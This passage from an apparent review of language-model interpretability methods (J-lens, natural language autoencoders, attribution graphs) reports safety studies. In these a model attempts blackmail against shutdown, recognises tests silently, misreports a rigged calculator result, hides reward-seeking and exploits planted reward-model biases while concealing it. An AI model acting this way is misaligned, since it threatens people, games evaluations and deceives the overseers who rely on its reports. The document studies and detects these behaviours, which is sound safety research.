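One experiment suggests that the boundary at layer 38 is real. The researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement didn't use the J-lens, so the lens can't have created the effect.

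### An audit of a model under test

The J-lens may also reveal considerations that a model leaves out of its answer. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", along with "leverage", "threat" and "survival". The last three words could just as easily describe the emails as a plan by the model. "Fake" is more informative because nothing in the emails presents them as staged.

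The researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words, then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

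Nanda warns that removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write the words. Once a model has written "this is a test", that sentence affects everything it writes afterwards, so part of the rise in blackmail could come from the absence of the sentence rather than the loss of silent recognition. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour than for confirming them, and he wants data on how often it raises false alarms.

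### What the lens can miss

Most concepts don't have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attempt to hijack a model through text it reads, appears in the lens as "prompt" and "injection", so the reader has to notice that the two words belong together. A more abstract idea may spread over many tokens or match none of them. The list also doesn't show how its words relate, so the reader has to infer this. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a correct chain of reasoning or from three loose associations.

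The decomposition is approximate. It replaces many nonlinear layers with an average linear map, and different sets of words can fit an activation about equally well. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and they don't know whether these reflect noise or content they don't recognise.

The method looks only for directions that make words more likely, so it can't discover an important nonverbal format. This also limits what the results can show about thought in general. If the lens doesn't find some content, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about safety, noting that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space altogether.

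### Comparison with the brain's global workspace

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a limited workspace that makes it available to all the processors. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version in which neurons with long-range connections broadcast this information. These neurons are densest in areas such as the prefrontal cortex.

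The closest thing to broadcasting in a model is how widely its components read and relay a direction. The networks inside the middle layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small group of attention heads, the units that move information between positions, seemed to specialise in relaying J-lens directions. Switching off the top 1% of such heads cut the rate at which the model reported injected thoughts from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it.

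Dehaene and Naccache call the findings "a landmark in consciousness research". They accept that J-space contents meet their criterion of global availability, meaning that the system can select information and use it flexibly, but they see only preliminary signs of their other criterion, self-monitoring. They aren't fully independent reviewers, since their exchanges with Anthropic led to new experiments and Dehaene used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of their text.

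They also list differences from the brain. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space consists of directions in units that also carry the model's other information. The J-space lacks the recurrent activity of the brain's workspace, although successive layers and generated text may partly make up for this. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

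In their first draft, they objected that the paper hadn't shown "ignition", the sudden, self-amplifying jump in brain activity when a stimulus becomes conscious. The later blended-country experiment partly addresses this objection. But the whole activation switched abruptly, with the J-space only somewhat ahead of it, so the result doesn't establish that the J-space has a special entry gate.

Dehaene and Naccache ask Anthropic to run the tests that neuroscientists use on people. One tests whether a system can learn the overall pattern of a sequence, such as four identical sounds followed by a different one, when that pattern conflicts with what usually comes next. Another is based on trace conditioning, in which an animal must link two events separated by a gap. In Claude's version, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with distractors between them. In preliminary results, suppressing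 the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

In a third test, the model had to avoid naming a concept that a passage implied, such as France. Removing the France direction from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked, but it made the model fail to avoid the name about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the prefrontal cortex's role in suppressing automatic responses. They also want to know whether the J-space represents the model's confidence and errors.

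Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, split the paper's claim into three. They accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning. They aren't yet convinced that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects. The strongest claim, that Claude has a workspace as the theory describes it, would also require separate modules that all receive the same broadcast, and the paper doesn't show that Claude has them.

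Butlin and colleagues also point out that broad influence might result from how the J-lens picks its directions. It selects vectors with large effects on later words, and such vectors could be influential for unrelated reasons. Butlin's group therefore wants to know how information enters the J-space, and whether the attention heads that relay it carry all of its contents faithfully or only fragments. The J-lens researchers cannot yet explain how contents enter.

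These results don't settle whether Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Butlin and colleagues consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability research has found, but they remain highly uncertain because information may be available for reasoning without being experienced. Dehaene and Naccache expect this distinction between availability and experience to disappear once science explains how conscious information is processed.

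### Replication on open models

Anthropic ran its main experiments on models whose weights aren't public, but it released code for the method and a demonstration on open models. The lens also takes little compute. According to Nanda, the paper's comparisons show that ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000.

Nanda and two colleagues built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. Nanda says the core claims replicated, though individual results were mixed. Swaps had a weak positive effect on verbal report, and instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well. Tests involving several languages and misspelled words worked well. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of experimental error or because the model is less capable.

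The most important discrepancy was on two-step factual questions. Swapping the intermediate changed Qwen's answer, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. We'd expect this if France and Paris were related as Nanda had suggested, so the Qwen result can't show that the model identified the country first. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. Until someone repeats the test with harder ones, the best evidence that such swaps redirect a genuine intermediate step comes from Anthropic's own models.

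Nanda's team also found an effect that the paper hadn't reported. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the lens after ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of verse. Steering the activations away from these tokens' directions made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The result is preliminary, and removing the directions without steering against them had little effect. But it shows how much the lens depends on vocabulary, since a model without such a token could represent the same thing and the J-lens would have no single word to display for it.

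## Translating a language model's state into sentences

A list of words from the J-lens doesn't show how the words are related, but a sentence could. Several groups have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the most ambitious version. Confabulation is a risk, as it is with sentence decoders for brain recordings.

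### Asking questions about an activation

The simplest method needs no training. A researcher copies an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into another run, in place of X in a prompt such as "The meaning of X is". The model then completes the sentence as though the activation were a word. Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, and SelfIE, by Chen and colleagues, both work roughly this way. But the model was not trained to interpret activations inserted this way, and SelfIE's answers change with how much the researcher scales up the activation.

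In *LatentQA*, Pan and colleagues trained a decoder model to answer questions about a language model's activations. Training requires questions paired with correct answers. The correct answer for an arbitrary activation is unknown, so the researchers control the conversation it comes from. In one example, the user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The decoder receives activations from that conversation and learns to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user.

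Karvonen and colleagues extended this approach in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An activation oracle also trains on classification questions and on predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations, which needs no labels. Training used about a million examples and took only 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

The oracles often give vague or invented answers, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They are also hard to test, because an oracle can recover the surrounding text from an activation and infer the answer from that, just as a decoder can infer Texas from traces of "Dallas". An oracle can also use details in the question to make up an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction.

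Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, instead took their training answers from experiments on the model. For example, they replaced an activation, recorded how the output changed, and trained an "explainer" model to predict the change. They also trained explainers to predict the effect of deleting part of the input, and to describe which inputs activate a feature. An automated judge scored how well the feature descriptions agreed with existing labels. A trained explainer scored 76 out of 100, while SelfIE scored 40, even with the best of five scales chosen for each feature.

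Li and colleagues found that a model generally learns to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it, even when the other model is larger, an advantage they call privileged access. They scored descriptions of activations much as OpenAI had scored its neuron labels. The correlation with the true values was 0.50 when Llama 3.1 8B explained itself and 0.34 when the 70-billion-parameter version explained it. But it was 0.49 when Llama 3 8B, a close relative, did the explaining. The advantage may therefore come more from sharing a format for activations than from anything special about self-explanation.

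### Training a natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a known answer for each activation. It tests a description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. (Chalnev arrived at a closely related design independently.) An NLA has two parts, both adapted from the model under study, whose own weights stay fixed:

1. The activation verbalizer is a full copy of the model. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, with the activation in place of one token's vector, and writes a few short passages.
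2. The activation reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the explanation. A learned affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift, turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

With $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the explanation, $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor, training minimises the squared error

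$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\|h - R(z)\|_2^2\big]$$

The researchers first rescale every activation to length one, so the NLA learns nothing about how long the original vector was. They report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA gives 0.24, the FVE is 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and doing no better than the average gives 0.

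Plain copies of the model are a bad starting point because the verbalizer writes nonsense, having never received a later layer's activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the features of the text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The summaries are only guesses about the activation, since Claude sees only the text, and the researchers say that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness".

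The verbalizer next trains by reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for open models, it writes several explanations of each activation, and the reconstructor's error on each explanation determines its reward. If three explanations give errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.3, so the update makes the first explanation more likely and the third less likely. At the same time, the reconstructor trains by ordinary regression on the new explanations.

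*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-started version, $V_0$. Leaving aside a logarithmic rescaling of the error, the quantity to maximise is the average of

$$-\|h - R(z)\|_2^2 \;-\; \beta \log \frac{V(z \mid h)}{V_0(z \mid h)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term counts against text that $V_0$ would have been unlikely to write, such as strings of code that only the reconstructor could interpret. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

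The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. As training went on, their explanations also did better on tests where the researchers knew something the activation should contain, though some gains were small. On one classification test, Opus 4.6's score rose only from 83% to 86%.

NLAs take a lot of computation to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the NLA's reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Explaining a single activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so researchers usually have to choose which parts of a long transcript to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced public access to NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B and warned about confabulation.

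### Identifying a state without describing it

A low reconstruction error shows that an explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld object that the explanation can still be wrong about what the activation does. They distinguish the part of an explanation that identifies the activation from the part that describes its role, and argue that reconstruction tests only the first.

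For the Dallas question, one explanation might be "Texas, which the model inferred from Dallas and is using to find the capital". Another might be "Texas, which the model associates with Dallas but isn't using to find the capital". These contradict each other about whether the model reasoned through Texas, but they share most of their words. A reconstructor that responds mainly to "Texas", "Dallas" and "capital" would therefore turn them into nearly the same vector. If the first left an error of 0.28 and the second 0.27, training would favour the second, regardless of which was true.

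Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that nothing in the training objective requires an explanation to be faithful. They did find that deleting a true claim from an explanation usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the trend was noisy and covered only claims about the input text. Deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that we'd expect this pattern if claims closer to the right topic help reconstruction more, since true claims are usually the closest.

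In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B to score candidate explanations of an activation. Each explanation's score was the cosine similarity between the vector reconstructed from it and the activation. The NLA's own explanation scored higher than explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed a single claim in the explanation, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher than the altered version only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that isn't clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

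However, Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original explanation was true. If it was already wrong about the trademark, the test compared two false explanations, and there was no reason for either to score higher. So the 60.2% measures how well the reconstructor detects a small change to the text, which isn't quite the same as detecting a falsehood. Even so, an overseer who wants to know whether a model is planning to help or to deceive depends on small differences like this one.

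The explanations could also mislead if the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code in which ordinary words carried hidden information. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to use the words' ordinary meanings. It fell much further when they compressed an explanation to two or three sentences or removed its contradictions, but those edits also remove information. Denamganaï similarly found that having another model reword an explanation did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting an explanation of a different activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds a reconstructor that was not trained alongside the verbalizer, which should reveal conventions that only the original pair share.

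### How often the explanations are wrong

The explanations can be inaccurate even without a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model compare the verbalizer's claims with the text that produced each activation. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post from the MATS research programme, the NLA for Opus 4.6 was correct about 64% of the time on themes, 28% on named entities and 24% on details. The errors tend to stay on topic. Given a passage about Korean history, for instance, the verbalizer named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

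True claims also recur more often than false ones in explanations of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and put little weight on individual details. Repetition provides only limited support, however, because neighbouring activations come from the same text and could lead to the same mistake.

The MATS researchers tested how much the explanations depend on the warm start. They asked Claude for different kinds of summary, then trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than Opus. When every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed that sentence from the explanations within 100 steps, presumably because a fixed sentence takes up space without helping to identify the activation.

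False summaries were harder to correct. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement about the text false:

| Warm start | FVE after training | Claims true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although nearly everything the second one wrote was false. Training lowered the ordinary NLA's share of true claims from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end, whereas Anthropic's error rate stayed roughly flat.

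The FVE may have come from a small true part of each explanation. Claude usually quoted the final word of the text correctly even when told to lie, and an NLA trained only on the passages about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67. This fits Šekrst and Geld's account, in which a few identifying words produce the score and the rest of the explanation contributes little. The Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations were right far more often than this small NLA's, but its FVE was lower, at 0.61, so a higher FVE doesn't mean more truthful explanations.

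### Checking explanations by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat explanations as hypotheses and test them with other methods. Their first case repeats a 2025 finding, reported by Lindsey and colleagues, that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible next rhyme before it began the second line. With Opus 4.6, the NLA's explanation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit, along with phrases that were not in the prompt.

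To test whether the plan affected the poem, the researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's state at the line break:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

At a high enough strength $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit". About half the time, the edit worked as intended and the line ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other lines were incoherent.

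Because the edited explanation contained both new words, the added vector may have just made the model more likely to write them. When the researchers replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding a difference vector to it, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme, although Haiku 3.5 changed its rhyme when they did this at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The evidence that Claude plans rhymes is therefore good, but it depends on Haiku 3.5 and the J-lens results as well as on the explanations for Opus.

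In the second case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had already worked out 491 and used that answer instead of the tool's. Attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence one another and the output, supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call, and the model drew more heavily on its earlier answer than on the tool's.

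The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. This interpretation rests on the explanations alone, and the verbalizer could have left out an earlier plan.

The NLA was most useful in explaining why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian long before the model switched, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't prevent the switch. In five transcripts, each switching to a different language, the explanations mentioned that language and rarely any other. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which only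 the prompt had been translated into English. Those examples exist whether or not the NLA's explanations are accurate. The explanations also suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker, but this is harder to confirm because a learned tendency to answer in Russian could produce similar explanations.

In the last case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a system prompt gave a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanation at the end of the formula so that even numbers brought a penalty, then steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions, averaged over five explanations. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. The model kept giving numbers, so the intervention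 hadn't just disrupted it.

This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit didn't contain the words the model went on to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty. The original state could then be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards even numbers. The experiment shows that a state connected with the reward influences the choice, but not which of these the state is. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and didn't seem to replicate through Claude's public interface.

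### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Researchers can see that the model suspects a test if it writes this down, but it might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases with an NLA for Opus 4.6. From each transcript they chose 50 random tokens of the model's response, generated an explanation at each, and had a grading model look for references to being evaluated. They counted the whole transcript as "aware" if the grader flagged even one explanation. In a check of 186 explanations, two of the researchers agreed with the grader 97% of the time. The paper and Anthropic's announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), give these rates:

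| Transcripts | Counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal coding sessions | 4% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

Both coding sessions that accounted for the 4% were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

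The researchers acknowledge that the absolute numbers mean little. If each explanation had an independent 0.5% chance of a false flag, 22% of transcripts would have at least one false flag among their 50 explanations. The low rate for ordinary conversations suggests that false flags are much rarer than 0.5%, at least for that kind of text. The measure can also miss real awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, probably because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant sentences.

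No one can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers made changes that should affect that belief. Steering the model with a vector for being tested raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations where they tried it, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were within the noise.

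Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but they deny that these results show that it is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. In one of the paper's own examples, the grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness. But a model could represent that a task looks like a benchmark without concluding anything about its own situation, much as a person can recognise an exam-style question in a textbook without thinking they are in an exam.

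The verbalizer might also draw the conclusion itself. It is a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may recognise a benchmark from an activation that represents only a coding problem in a certain style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that a verbalizer can make inferences beyond what the activation contains. They suggest that reading one activation at a time leaves less room for this than asking the model a follow-up question about the whole transcript. That seems reasonable, but one activation can still contain a lot about its context.

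Some evidence favours the stronger interpretation. In three alignment evaluations, steering the model away from test awareness reduced both the NLA measure and how often the model wrote that it suspected a test. It is not obvious why a state that represented only formatting would affect those statements. Explanations in the blackmail test also went beyond format, and one described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Gurnee and colleagues' blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a related state affects behaviour in at least one test. For benchmarks such as SWE-bench, the evidence that the model recognises a type of task is stronger than the evidence that it believes it is being tested.

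A better test would use prompts that separate artificiality from the model's belief that it is being tested. Real requests from users who write in a stilted, exam-like style should raise the NLA measure if it tracks artificiality, while natural-looking tests that the model has other reasons to recognise should raise it if it tracks belief. Another approach is to train a model to have evaluation awareness, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). There, an activation oracle receives activations from three depths of the model and is asked whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The researchers present the two options in both orders, in case the oracle tends to pick whichever comes last.

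### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an auditor investigate a model with a planted motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

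The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded if it discovered that the model was exploiting known biases in reward models; noticing only the chocolate didn't count. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools, including sparse autoencoders. The researchers had changed an existing grading scheme to credit evidence from inside the model. This could have favoured the NLA, although they checked the new scheme against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. When the auditor could search only the documents that described the study, it did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help.

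The auditor may not have been reading the motive from the activations. The NLA's training text didn't mention the Oxford study, but the researchers built the NLA from the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the study. An activation that represented only chocolate in a recipe might have led the verbalizer to write about reward-model biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as drawing out the model's latent knowledge, which could still be true if some of that knowledge came from the verbalizer's weights.

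One result suggests that the activations mattered too. The NLA used in the audit read a layer just before the model's midpoint, while NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Lindsey and colleagues had found features for reward-model bias near the midpoint and not in later layers. If the verbalizer had relied only on its weights, the choice of layer should have made less difference. A more direct test would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 responding to the same recipe prompts. If it still wrote about reward-model biases, the motive would be coming from the verbalizer.

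## From decoded contents to steps of reasoning

Probes, the J-lens and natural language autoencoders can all find "Texas" while a language model is answering the Dallas question, but this doesn't establish that the model reasoned from Texas to Austin. The word "Dallas" might trigger two separate associations, a fast one with Texas and a slower one with Austin. A decoder would then find Texas before Austin on every run, and the right state before the right capital for any number of other cities, even if the model never used the state to find the capital. In that case, erasing Texas would leave the answer unchanged.

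To show that the sequence is reasoning, a researcher has to show that Texas comes before Austin, that the later state depends on the earlier one, and that the answer depends on both. Decoding can establish the order, but showing dependence requires an intervention, such as a J-lens swap or an edit to an NLA explanation.

### Tracing the Dallas question

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They first drew an attribution graph. The nodes of such a graph are mostly features active on one prompt, and its edges are estimates of how much each feature contributes to other features and to the output.

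Because single neurons rarely match single concepts, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw the graph from a substitute, in which a cross-layer transcoder imitates the small networks inside the model's layers. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The researchers also fix the attention weights at the values they had on the real prompt. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then a simple product:

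$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, if a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 3 units from Texas features and 1 directly from Dallas features, three-quarters of that input comes through Texas. Real graphs have far too many edges to read, so the researchers remove the weakest and group related features by hand.

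In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to "Austin". But the graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to take the two steps and use a shortcut at the same time.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the group that promotes capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the group that promotes capitals weakened and the Texas features stayed about the same. Suppressing that group directly made the model continue with words that weren't capitals. The model therefore seems to work out the state and the kind of answer required along largely separate routes.

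For the main test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said "Dallas", so a direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain the new answer. However, the California features might already include part of the direction for Sacramento. The same objection applied to the J-lens experiments, where the best evidence against it was that swapping the intermediate took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answer.

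The swap also doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas. In the example, moving the 3 units from Texas to California gives Sacramento 3 and leaves Austin with 1 from the direct route. If the direct route had supplied 4, Austin would have won 4 to 3, but a researcher could still have obtained "Sacramento" by doubling the strength of the California features. Lindsey and colleagues needed stronger injections for some swaps, where the new content wasn't a US state. The result shows that the state can determine the answer, but not that it normally contributes most of the support for it.

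### What the substitute model adds to the uncertainty

The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of them active at each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues represent what the transcoder fails to reconstruct as "error nodes" in the graph. These influence other nodes but have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so the graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last token, but not why the model attended to Dallas. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed only that the model answered "B" because of features active on option B, not how it had picked out 1945.

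Even a substitute that matches every activation could compute them differently. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the substitute and in the real model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over later layers. In a separate test, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The graph is therefore useful for suggesting hypotheses, but many of them could be wrong.

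A transcoder can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations that gives the same output, and this likely error matters directly for the Dallas question. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates it in a small Boolean network whose mechanism is known. The sparsity penalty helps to explain the error, because it grows with the length of a feature's combined output vector across layers. If a feature writes to one layer with strength 1, that vector has length 1, and writing to a second layer with the same strength raises the length only to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Two separate features would have a total length of 2. Training therefore favours having an early feature write the final result directly over adding a feature for the intermediate step.

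This bias would tend to hide a Texas step, so it is unlikely to explain why the graph contains one. But the direct route from Dallas to Austin could be partly an artefact, because the transcoder might represent a genuine two-step route as a shortcut. The California swap doesn't test the direct route, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the Texas step.

Šekrst and Geld point out that the real model produced "Sacramento", and that a badly wrong substitute would probably have predicted effects that failed to appear. They conclude that this reduces the dependence on the substitute but doesn't remove it, because the features the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder. The effects on other features are weaker evidence than the model's answer, because the researchers held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects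 before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes. The Dallas result therefore shows that a model can reason in two silent steps, but not how often models do so.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Activation patching is a more general intervention that doesn't need a transcoder. A researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and observes how the output changes. If the researcher first writes down an algorithm that predicts the new output, the test is called an interchange intervention.

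Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that it first computes $S_1 = x + y$, stores the result at some location $L_1$, and then adds $z$. For the input (1, 2, 3) the answer is 6. For (4, 5, 6) the intermediate sum is 9. If the researcher copies the activation at $L_1$ from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the hypothesis predicts

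$$(4 + 5) + 3 = 12$$

If the network still answers 6, then changing $L_1$ made no difference. If it answers 15, $L_1$ probably holds the complete sum.

An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis, but a single swap isn't enough. If $L_1$ held $y + z$ instead, the prediction would be $1 + (5 + 6)$, which is also 12. Taking the activation from (4, 6, 9) would separate the two hypotheses, because the first predicts 13 and the second predicts 16. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the algorithm $C$ and the network $N$ to agree for every pair of inputs $a$ and $a'$:

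$$C^{S_1 \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L_1 \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

Each side is the output for $a$ when the intermediate value comes from $a'$. Digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. If the network passes for every intermediate variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means every change to a variable in the algorithm has a matching change in the network with the same effect on the answer.

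A probe can't provide this evidence, because it might read $z$ from $L_1$ even if the later layers use that location only for $x + y$. Geiger and colleagues show this formally with a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

They also tried the method on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words such as "every" and "no". A fine-tuned version of the language model BERT got 88% of these problems right, and an older kind of network got 46%. The interchange interventions showed that BERT partly followed the tree of smaller logical comparisons that defines the correct answers, while the weaker network showed no sign of this structure. BERT's partial match does not meet the strict definition, which allows no exceptions. Researchers who study large models usually have to settle for an approximate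 match.

### How an intervention can mislead

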